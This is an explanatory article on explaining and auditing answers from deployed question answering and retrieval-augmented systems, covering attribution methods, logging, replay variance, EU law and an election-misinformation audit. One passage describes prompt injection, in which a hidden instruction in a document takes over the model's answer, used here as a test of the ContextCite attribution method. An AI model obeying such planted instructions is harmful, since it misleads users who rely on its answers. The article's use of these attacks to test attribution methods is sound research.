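# Explaining and monitoring the answers of deployed question answering systems

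## What question answering systems do and what it means to explain an answer

A question answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, whereas older search engines return a list of pages. People use these systems as chat assistants, as the written answers above search results, and as specialist tools for lawyers and doctors. Most now run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by repeating this prediction. What the model learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterward. Nobody can read the reasons for an answer directly from these numbers, so explaining an answer requires a method.

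An explanation here is an account of why and how the model produced a particular answer. It differs from an argument that the answer is true, and much of the trouble in this field comes from confusing the two.

### Kinds of system

The simplest question answering systems take a question and a passage, pick a starting word and an ending word in the passage, and copy out the text from one to the other. The answer clearly comes from the passage, but it may still be unclear why the system chose that span over a neighbouring one.

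A language model answering from memory uses knowledge that training stored in its weights, which papers call parametric knowledge. The model has no passage to read, so there is no source document to cite for its answer.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and adds them to a language model's context, which is the text the model has available when it writes an answer. Some other systems find sources after the answer is written. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compares several designs. ALCE retrieves 100 passages, narrows them to a few, and puts those in the prompt with an instruction to cite. RARR has the model answer first, then runs a web search, takes five pages and looks for snippets that agree with the answer. The pages RARR finds may be good evidence, but they cannot have influenced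 the answer because the model had already written it.

Last, a reasoning model that searches writes out intermediate steps (its reasoning text) before its final answer and issues queries along the way. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to use a text-based browser, was an early similar system. Each query can depend on the contents of the previous page, so a poor second search may determine an answer that appears ten steps later.

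### One question through a RAG system

Suppose someone types "In what year was the Eiffel Tower completed?" into a RAG system. The system turns the question into a search query, which may be the same text or a shorter version such as "Eiffel Tower completion year". A small model converts the query into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The retriever compares this vector with the vectors of the passages in its index, the stored collection it can search, and returns the five closest passages.

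Passage 1 gives the tower's height, passage 2 the date the builders finished (March 1889), and passage 3 the date work began (January 1887). Passage 4 describes the World's Fair of 1889, where the tower opened, and mentions that the tower was finished that year. Passage 5 is about repainting. The system joins the developer's instructions (answer from the passages, cite by number), the five passages and the question into one context, and the model starts to write. When it reaches the year, it gives 1889 a probability of 0.97 (all probabilities in this example are invented). The reader sees a sentence with the year 1889 and a link to passage 2.

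If we remove all five passages and ask the same model the question again, it might still give 1889 a probability of 0.94, because the date is famous and must occur many times in any large body of training text. So although the year is right and the citation is sound, the reader cannot tell whether the answer came from passage 2, passage 4, or the model's training.

### Right, supported, and why

People tend to confuse three questions about an answer: whether it is right, whether a source supports it, and why the model gave it. The first depends on the facts, the second on the source document, and the third on the model. Almost any combination of findings is possible. If passage 2 gave 1899 because of a misprint, a model that copied it would be wrong even though its source fully supported the answer, and the misprint would explain the error. If the model took 1887 from passage 3, the answer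 would be wrong and nothing in the index would support it, but passage 3 would still be the explanation an engineer needs.

An explanation can be complete even when the model performs very badly. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) point out in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that evidence for an explanation concerns whether it accurately describes the model's behaviour, not whether the model is right about the world. The literature does not always distinguish explaining a model's behaviour from showing that its answer is correct. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists retrieval-augmented generation as one form of explanation for a single output, alongside written reasoning and attribution methods (which score how much each part of the input contributed to the answer). A retrieved passage may be part of an explanation, but until someone has shown that it affected the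 answer, it is only evidence about the subject of the question.

Worledge and colleagues say that a source corroborates an answer if its content supports the answer. Their test returns 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Support can mean that the words match exactly, that the answer is a fair paraphrase, or that the answer follows logically from the source. Whether a source corroborates an answer does not depend on which model wrote the answer.

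A source contributes to a model's answer if it affected how that model produced it. Contribution is scored from 0 to 1 by comparing the answer with what the same model would have answered if trained without that source. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "3,475 kilometers" when asked for the diameter of the moon. If the model would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers" when trained without a certain document, that document contributes, because the weaker answer does not support the original one. The document would not count if the retrained model had answered "3,475,000 meters", since only the wording would have changed.

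Their contributing sources are all training documents. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply the same distinction to text in the context, where the counterfactual takes far less compute to test. One can delete the passage and measure how the probability of the answer changes. They also note that when a model misreads a fact, a search for corroborating sources may find nothing, while a search for contributing sources should find the misread passage.

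The Eiffel Tower answer shows the opposite difficulty. Passage 2 supports it, but removing passage 2 changes almost nothing, because the model can still draw on passage 4 and its own memory. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, describe how a supporting passage can score near zero when the model's weights already hold the same fact. A low score can therefore mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model did not need it, so a system that discards low-scoring passages could lose evidence a reader would want for checking the answer.

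### Faithfulness and plausibility

Explanations can be judged on plausibility and faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, point out that a printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince no one. They also describe asking people how they would reach the answer and presenting their reply as the model's reasoning, which would be plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

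Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Experts' judgements measure only how plausible an explanation looks. Better user performance with an explanation does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results improve, even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on.

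They worry most about explanations that are convincing but false. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An odd-looking explanation is less dangerous but hard to interpret. Lyu and colleagues observe that either the explanation is unfaithful or the model actually reasons oddly.

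Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input where it doesn't match the model's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful. This suits someone investigating a single answer, who needs an explanation that holds for the Eiffel Tower question and its near variants, even if it fails on poetry. But researchers still haven't agreed on a formal definition of faithfulness, and different measures of it can give conflicting results.

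### What an explanation should let people do

Faithfulness says what an explanation must match. It leaves open what shape the explanation should have, and on that there is real disagreement.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that people come to understand a system by acting on it, and that fluent text gives them little to act on. They imagine a clinic deciding which chest-pain patients to send for a same-day heart review. A simple score adds 1 for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for raised troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) and 0.5 for age over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is a clear cause unrelated to the heart; a total of 2 or more qualifies the patient for the review. An older patient with an abnormal trace and a pending blood test scores 1.5. When the test shows raised troponin, the nurse changes one field, the score rises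 to 2.5, and everyone can see why. Then the clinic installs a chatbot. The physician asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and it replies that this depends on the overall picture. The reply is medically sensible, but the staff have no fixed rule to check it against.

The invented scenario favours the score, which was designed to have four inputs. Pafla and colleagues limit their claim to open-ended chat and allow that editable intermediate steps could supply what is missing. A RAG system already has some of this structure. A reader who can switch off passage 2 and run the question again can see whether the answer changes.

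The opposing view is that a good causal account is enough, whatever the interface. *Position* (2026), which calls explainable AI "causality in disguise", holds that the true structural causal model answers every explanatory question completely. Such a model consists of variables, functions that specify how each variable depends on the others, and background factors with their probabilities. To work out what would have happened if an input had been different, one infers the background factors from what did happen, changes the input, and computes the result. For example, this could show whether the system would still have answered 1889 in a particular run without passage 2.

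This claim is weaker than it sounds, because *Position* defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true causal model predicts, which makes that model sufficient almost by definition. The full causal model of a large network would also be about as hard to read as a printout of its weights. A readable explanation therefore has to idealise, or deliberately simplify, as physicists do when they treat gas molecules as if they did not interact. "Either passage 2 or passage 4 is enough, and memory will do if both are missing" is an idealised causal account of the Eiffel Tower answer. It is false in detail but may be all that an investigator needs. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, grants that intentional distortion is commonplace in science but finds that common explanation methods often fail as idealisations. Calling a method simplified therefore defends it only if someone has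 checked that what it leaves out does not matter to the case at hand.

Pafla and colleagues also reply that causal models work well once people agree on the variables, but that in practice people often disagree about which variables to use. The cause of an answer could be passage 2, one sentence in it, the retriever's ranking, or the instruction to cite. This objection is probably less serious for a RAG system than in a clinic, partly because passages and prompts are separate inputs that an engineer can change one at a time. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) recommends both a complete causal narrative and an interactive way to explore contrasting cases. That seems sensible for a deployed system, which could state the simplified causal claim and then let a doubtful reader change the input to see whether the claim holds.

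### What deployment changes, and what an investigator can reach

Researchers mostly develop explanation methods on benchmarks, where every question has a known answer. A live system has no answer key, so it is hard to tell whether an answer is right. The missing key is less of a problem for explaining why the model gave an answer, because explanation methods have to work on wrong answers as well as right ones.

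A deployed model's weights are fixed, at least until the next release. This rules out redesigning the model to be easier to explain and, in practice, retraining it without a suspect document. This leaves post-hoc methods, which Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, define as methods that provide an explanation after training. They see accountability as perhaps the core reason for wanting an explanation, since somebody must be able to say how a model caused harm.

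The model's weights stay fixed until someone retrains it, but developers reword prompts and editors add and delete documents far more often than that. If someone corrects passage 2 overnight, running the Eiffel Tower question again in the morning tests a different system.

Readers need different things from an explanation. Merry and colleagues define an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose. *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* (Mahon, Ford and Hackett, 2026) starts from counterfactuals and adds that a good explanation must take account of what the listener already believes. For example, being told that the system would have said 1889 without its passages is informative to someone who assumes that it only repeats them, but not to an engineer who already expected this.

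How far an investigator can get depends on access. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it.

| Access | What it adds | Methods it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Sending inputs; reading answers, citations and any reasoning text | Changing one thing in the input and comparing answers; checking whether cited passages support the claims |
| Token probabilities | Seeing how likely a given answer was | Finer attribution scores for passages, as in the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues |
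| Weights | Reading and altering the model's internal activations; computing gradients (how the output shifts with a tiny change inside or at the input) | Gradient-based attribution; probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from activations; interventions inside the model |
| Training data | Searching the documents the model learned from | Estimating which training documents influenced an answer |

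Of the five families of method that Lyu and colleagues compare, only counterfactual intervention, which changes something and observes the effect, can work from inputs and outputs alone, as the first row requires. The second row is also limited, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues need the probability of the original answer under an altered context, and some commercial interfaces report probabilities only for text the model has just generated. An investigator can instead run the altered question many times and count how often the model answers 1889, but this takes many more calls and gives a rougher estimate.

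Access to the model is also separate from control over its context. A company that builds its product on another company's model may not have access to the weights, but it controls the index and the prompt, so it can delete passage 2. A member of the public who uses the product can only rephrase the question, and each rephrasing may retrieve five different passages.

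## Recording an answer and finding the stage that went wrong

An engineer who wants to rerun the Eiffel Tower question without passage 2 needs to know what the passage said when the user asked. An investigation therefore depends on what the system stored at the time, because some information may be impossible to reconstruct later.

### What to store

Suppose a user complains that the system said the tower was completed in 1887. The complaint and the run counts and probabilities below are invented. An engineer would want a record of the following.

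| Record | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Question as typed, with earlier messages | Whether the conversation had changed its meaning, for instance to the start of the works |
| Rewritten query | Whether the system searched for something the user did not ask |
| Index version | Whether passage 2 was there that day, and what it said |
| Retrieved passages, in order | What the retriever found; models often make less use of text in the middle of a long context |
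| Full prompt | What the model received, including the developer's instructions and any cuts |
| Model version | Which weights to test |
| Sampling settings | How much chance entered into the choice of each token |
| Token probabilities | Whether 1887 was the model's firm choice or an unlucky draw |
| Reasoning text, or the provider's summary of it | What the model wrote before answering, though a summary may omit the step that matters |
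| Tool calls and their results | Which searches and pages came before the answer, and in what order |

An operator who can keep only one of these should probably keep the full prompt, because it is enough to rerun the model without the retriever. Token probabilities are the easiest to lose, since some interfaces will not supply them for an old answer.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does, has conventions for generative AI. A trace records one request and consists of spans, each covering one operation. In *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, one span covers a call in which a model writes a response or requests a tool. The conventions still have "development" status, so field names may change. The current version is in a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*.

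The format has separate fields for the model a developer requested and the model that responded. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics*, these names may help identify the system in use. The provider's name is less reliable, because some hosting platforms offer other companies' models through an OpenAI-compatible interface.

### Why a replay can differ

Even with a complete record, running the same prompt again may produce a different answer, most often because of sampling. If the model gives 1889 a probability of 0.97 and the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, about 3 runs in 100 will give something else. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. If developers set it to zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

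Some variation can remain at temperature zero because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because the computer rounds −10²⁰ + 1 to −10²⁰. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds. This usually changes each probability very little, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. The model then generates the rest of the answer from a different text. A long piece of reasoning has thousands of places where this can happen.

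The provider may also have changed the model, its hidden instructions or a safety filter without changing the name. Developers can reduce this risk by requesting a dated model version where the provider offers one. They can also ask the system the same set of questions every day. If the answers shift when nobody has changed the index or the prompt, the model is the likely cause. Researchers led by Sarah Cen did this in 2024, asking a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily and collecting more than 16 million responses, as Fortune (2025) reported.

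To investigate a single complaint, an engineer needs to repeat the run and count the answers, because getting 1889 once shows very little. If the fault occurs in 3% of runs, 20 runs have a 46% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.97²⁰), and 100 runs have a 95% chance. Comparisons also need many runs. If 97 of 100 runs give 1889 with passage 2 and 93 of 100 give it without, the four-point gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

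Repeating the run several times, both from the stored prompt and through the whole system, helps locate the fault. If the stored prompt keeps producing 1887 and the whole system no longer does, something before the model has probably changed. However, counts describe what the model tends to do, and the user saw one particular answer. If 1887 had a probability of 0.02 and happened to be sampled, that explains the answer correctly, but it doesn't explain why the model gave 1887 even that much probability.

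### A dispute over the interface

The same model can also behave differently depending on how people reach it, which became a point of dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions, Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated a third of the time, Microsoft's Copilot a quarter and ChatGPT a tenth.

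McQue (2026) covered the test for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, the interface developers use to build on a model, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that its internal check had found Claude's API and web answers comparable. Both statements appear in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story.

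Anthropic's objection has some basis. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* reports that chatbots and APIs using the same model can differ, sometimes greatly, because companies add safeguards to their own chatbots. Meta and Google had given a similar defence in an earlier dispute, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. But any missing safeguard would not necessarily have corrected the errors. In one of them, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Better evidence would be answers to the same question from both interfaces on the same day, recorded with the model version, the hidden instructions and whether web search was on. Nobody can now collect those answers for October, because Anthropic has since updated the default instructions on its website. Anyone who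 logs answers for a later audit should therefore also record the interface.

The error rates also don't show how the Michigan mistake arose. Claude may have found an out-of-date page, or missed the right page and answered from memory. Someone with access to the system's records could check.

### Locating the stage

A RAG system can lose a correct answer at four points. For the 1887 complaint, an engineer would check whether the date 1889 was in the index, whether the retriever returned a passage containing it, whether that passage was included in the context, and whether the model used it.

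The engineer should first run a plain text search of the index for the date, since the retriever itself may be at fault. If the date is missing, someone needs to add a document. If the date is there but none of the five passages has it, the engineer can run the user's original wording against the same index version. If that returns passage 2, the rewritten query was at fault; otherwise, the ranking was. If the retriever returned passage 2 but the stored prompt lacks it, the fault is in packing, the step that cuts the retrieved text to fit a token limit.

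The remaining possibility is that the prompt contained 1889 and the model still answered 1887. A quick test is to give the model passage 2 alone. If it then answers 1889, it can extract the date from that passage, and something else in the prompt probably caused the error, most likely the start date of January 1887 in passage 3. Measuring how much each passage contributed to the answer requires the attribution methods in the next section.

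These checks assume that the engineer knows the right answer. An engineer who doesn't can trace the model's answer instead, looking for 1887 in the prompt, then in the retrieved passages, then in the index. Tracing often explains the answer better because it also catches errors in the sources. If 1887 is in none of these, the most likely cause is the model's memory or faulty reasoning. If the model searches several times, the engineer has to repeat the checks for each search. A correct answer can also hide a retrieval failure, when the model can supply the date from memory.

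Packing is easy to overlook because the usual measure of retrieval, recall@k, is calculated before any text is cut. It is the share of the needed documents that appear among the top k results. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) examined the text left after packing. The main experiment used 500 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. Bala retrieved passages, packed them into a budget of 160 tokens by several methods, and had a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, answer the questions. Bala then checked whether the correct answer appeared word for word in the packed text.

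The retriever found every document the question needed in 7,739 cases, where a case is one run of a question under one packing method. Packing still lost the answer in 27% of these cases. F1 measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the reference answer, from 0 to 1. The average F1 score was 0.61 when packing kept the answer and 0.20 when it did not. The share of exact matches fell from 50% to 11%.

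Those figures could partly reflect easy questions whose answers are also easy to keep. Bala's two interventions help check for this. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one packing method included more of the needed documents but did not keep the answer more often, and F1 did not improve. On HotpotQA, a compression tool that deletes individual tokens kept the answer 24 percentage points less often than Bala's own packing method, and F1 was 0.125 lower. The second result is weaker evidence because deleting tokens also makes the rest of the passage harder to read.

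The 27% is not an estimate for deployed systems, because a budget of 160 tokens is little more than a paragraph and most products allow far more. Bala also notes that some of the lost answers were still present in different wording. For example, a search for "1889" would miss a passage saying that the tower was finished "two years after work began in 1887". The check itself should still work on deployed systems, and it takes almost no work if the operator has stored the prompt.

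Bala's figures also show failures at other stages. Half the responses did not exactly match the answer even when it was in the context, although some may be correct in a different form, such as "March 1889" for "1889". On a third benchmark, MuSiQue, the retriever found all the needed documents for only 18% of questions, so better packing could not help much.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, an operator's duty to keep records or explain an answer depends mainly on what people use the answer for. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires only systems the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use. The article does not mention prompts or retrieved passages. It sets minimum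 contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the reference database and the input that led to a match. These roughly correspond to the index version and the question in a question answering system. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

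Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed both through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

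Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on output from an Annex III system (other than one for critical infrastructure), and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the wording. A bank could arguably meet the requirement by describing how its staff used the model's answer, without finding out why the model gave it.

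The Omnibus kept the AI Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows, and did not postpone Article 86. But it did postpone the rules that class a system as high-risk and the date that decides which older systems are exempt. Read literally, the right in Article 86 is therefore in force but may apply to almost no systems until December 2027.

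The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, at least when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Article 15(1)(h)). The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data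 protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring faithful explanations, and the court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual test. A controller that kept no record of the input would struggle to provide a faithful explanation or a counterfactual one. The GDPR right also takes priority over Article 86, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide an explanation, as the research programme AlgoSoc points out. The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

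Most question answering falls outside all of these duties because it involves no decision about the person asking. This is true when someone asks when the Eiffel Tower was completed, when a shop's help desk answers a customer, and when a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline, however harmful the error. A medical assistant that counts as a high-risk device would have to keep logs from August 2028, but that status would not bring it under Article 86, which is limited to Annex III. If an employer gives a chatbot a CV and rejects the applicant on its advice, however, that use could fall under Article 86 even if a manager made the final decision. Article 15(1)(h) is harder to invoke once a person has genuinely weighed the case. Chatbots outside the high-risk class do have transparency duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, but telling users that they are talking to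 a machine does not explain its answers.

### How much to keep

For most systems, then, the operator decides what to log, and privacy is a good reason not to keep everything. People ask chatbots about their illnesses and debts. Retrieved passages may contain other people's data, such as a personnel file that the user is allowed to read but the engineer reading the logs is not. Old versions of an index also keep documents that someone has since asked the operator to erase. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an earlier version of the standard, allowed tools to capture prompts and answers but required a way to turn this off, partly for privacy.

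Removing names from the log is only a partial solution because it changes the prompt, so a replay no longer tests the original prompt. This hardly matters for a question about the Eiffel Tower, but it could matter a great deal for one about a named patient.

A reasonable compromise is to keep version numbers, settings and passage identifiers for every answer, and to delete the full text after a few weeks unless someone complains. The operator can also keep a hash of the prompt, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. If the user has saved the conversation, an engineer can rebuild the prompt and use the hash to confirm that it matches the original. Hashing the question alone protects privacy less well, because anyone can compute the hashes of likely questions and look for a match.

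Under this scheme, a complaint that arrives three months late may be impossible to investigate fully. That seems acceptable for questions about landmarks, but an operator whose system helps decide who gets a loan should keep the full record for at least as long as the applicant can contest the decision.

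## Finding which parts of the input decided the answer

An engineer with the full prompt can change part of it, rerun the model and see whether the answer changes. Attribution methods do this systematically and score each part of the input by how much it affects the answer. Researchers first built these methods to score single words, when most question answering systems were small models that read one passage, and later adapted them to score whole passages.

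### Scoring words

The simplest method, occlusion, deletes a word or replaces it with a placeholder and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. If a model gives the answer 1889 a probability of 0.97 for the full Eiffel Tower question and 0.70 without the word "completed", that word scores 0.27 (all probabilities for this question are invented). Scoring all eight words in the question takes nine calls (runs of the model), one for the full question and one for each missing word. The altered questions are unlike the text the model learned from, which may cause part of the drop. Two words that carry the same information can also both score near zero, because the model can still use one when the other is removed.

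LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many versions of the input, each with several words deleted at random. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output for each version as a constant plus a weight for every word present. These weights are the scores. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that the user has to choose the measure of closeness by rule of thumb.

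Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the n parts of the input, and v(S) is the probability of the original answer when the input contains only the parts in the set S. The score of part i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the rise in probability when i joins S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. In other words, one adds the parts in a random order, notes the rise when i arrives, and averages over all orders. The scores add up to the difference between the probability with every part and the probability with none. However, n parts form 2ⁿ sets, so 20 words would need over a million calls, and in practice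 people sample some of the orders. Lundberg and Lee showed in 2017 that LIME also yields Shapley values if one weights its samples in a particular way.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, requires access to the weights. Plain gradients reflect only tiny changes, and when a model is already 97% sure, a tiny change to any word may do almost nothing, even if deleting the word would do a lot. The method therefore starts from an uninformative baseline b, such as a row of blank tokens, moves in small steps to the real input x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

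IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the probability of the answer, α runs from 0 (the baseline, b) to 1 (the real input, x), and xᵢ is one of the numbers in the vector that represents a word. Adding the results for all the numbers in that vector gives the word's score, and the scores of all the words add up to F(x) − F(b). A few dozen to a few hundred steps usually approximate the integral well enough. Choosing the baseline is harder, because a different one can change the scores and no blank question is obviously correct.

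### What word scores revealed in older systems

Mudrakarta and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, applied integrated gradients to systems that answered questions about images, tables and passages of text. They found that the systems often ignored the important words in the question. One system answered "very" both when asked how symmetrical the bricks on a building were and when asked how asymmetrical they were. Using the scores to choose which words they could safely change, they cut the accuracy of an image system from 61.1% to 19% and that of a table system from 33.5% to 3.3%. This is decent evidence that the scores are accurate, since the attacks would have failed if the low-scoring words had mattered.

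Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. On SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, the average question shrank from 11.5 words to 2.3. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The remaining words were usually not the ones that had scored highest for importance in the full question. This is a problem for occlusion and LIME, because both rely on the probabilities a model gives its answers when words are removed, and those probabilities can be high even when the remaining text is nonsense.

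Elaborate methods did not always do better than simple ones. One study compared input perturbation, a method in the same family as occlusion, with LIME and with the model's own attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others. The model answered questions from text documents and a knowledge base, which stores facts in a fixed format. Perturbation did better than the other two both in an automatic test and when people used the explanations to work out which of several models was better. The agreement between the two tests is reassuring, but an explanation can help people choose a model without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation shows. Madsen and colleagues report contradictory conclusions in the literature about whether attention weights explain anything.

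### Removing passages one at a time

In a RAG system, the passage is a more convenient unit of attribution than the word. Deleting a passage leaves text that still reads normally, there are fewer passages than words, and an engineer can do something about a bad passage.

Occlusion applied to passages goes by the name of leave-one-out. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of passage i as

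score(i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without i)

where R is the original answer, Q the question and C the context. The logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum. The method needs one call for the full context and one for each passage, so five passages take six calls. The model doesn't write a new answer in these calls. The engineer supplies the original answer and reads off the probability of each token, which is quicker than generating text.

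A passage's score depends on which tokens of the answer are scored. If the system wrote "The Eiffel Tower was completed in March 1889", the probability of the whole sentence depends partly on its wording, so a passage could score highly for supplying the word "completed". Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore let users select part of the answer and score it given the text before it. An engineer investigating a complaint about the date would select only the year.

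### ContextCite

Leave-one-out over sentences can take hundreds of model calls for a long context, because it removes one sentence at a time. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, keeps the number of calls low by removing many sentences at once, much as LIME does with words.

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make a random selection, keeping each sentence with probability one half.
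3. Run the model on the selection and record the probability p of the original answer. Convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
4. Repeat with new selections, 32 times in the cheapest version.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts these values from which sentences were present, using LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to exactly zero.
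6. Use the weights as the scores.

In one example, 32 selections were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, the method can use fewer than the 98 observations that ordinary regression would need to estimate 98 unknowns. In theory, the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. The calls can run in parallel, and once they are done, scoring another part of the same answer takes almost no extra computation.

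Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks. They removed the top-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They also made fresh random removals and checked how well the scores predicted the ranking of their effects. Even with 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. Attention came close on the Llama-3-8B model but did badly on Phi-3-mini. As Trinh and colleagues point out, both tests favour methods built on removals because the tests also use removals.

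A more independent check uses text planted to change the model's answer. In a successful prompt injection attack, an instruction hidden in a document takes over the answer, so the researcher knows which text was responsible. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in about 99% of successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and in 85% to 90% on Phi-3-mini.

Some failures follow from the design. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the context may score zero for the age, because the model could compute it from the sentence it had just written. Removing a sentence can also change what its neighbours mean, for instance by making a "he" refer to someone else. The linear model fails when several sentences contain the same information, which is common in RAG because retrievers look for passages that resemble the question and therefore each other.

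### Two passages with the same date

Passages 2 and 4 of the Eiffel Tower example both give 1889. A smaller model that has memorized the date less firmly than the earlier one might behave as follows.

| Passages in the context | Probability of 1889 |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.96 |
| All except passage 2 | 0.95 |
| All except passage 4 | 0.95 |
| Only 1, 3 and 5 | 0.80 |

Leave-one-out gives passages 2 and 4 a score of 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01 each (using plain probabilities instead of logarithms, to keep the arithmetic simple). Removing both passages lowers the probability by 0.16, so someone who saw only the individual scores would wrongly conclude that neither passage mattered.

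To compute the Shapley values, we keep passages 1, 3 and 5 in place and add passages 2 and 4 in each possible order. Adding passage 2 first raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.95, a gain of 0.15. Adding it after passage 4 raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.96, a gain of 0.01. Its Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.08. Passage 4 also gets 0.08, and the two values add up to the full gain of 0.16.

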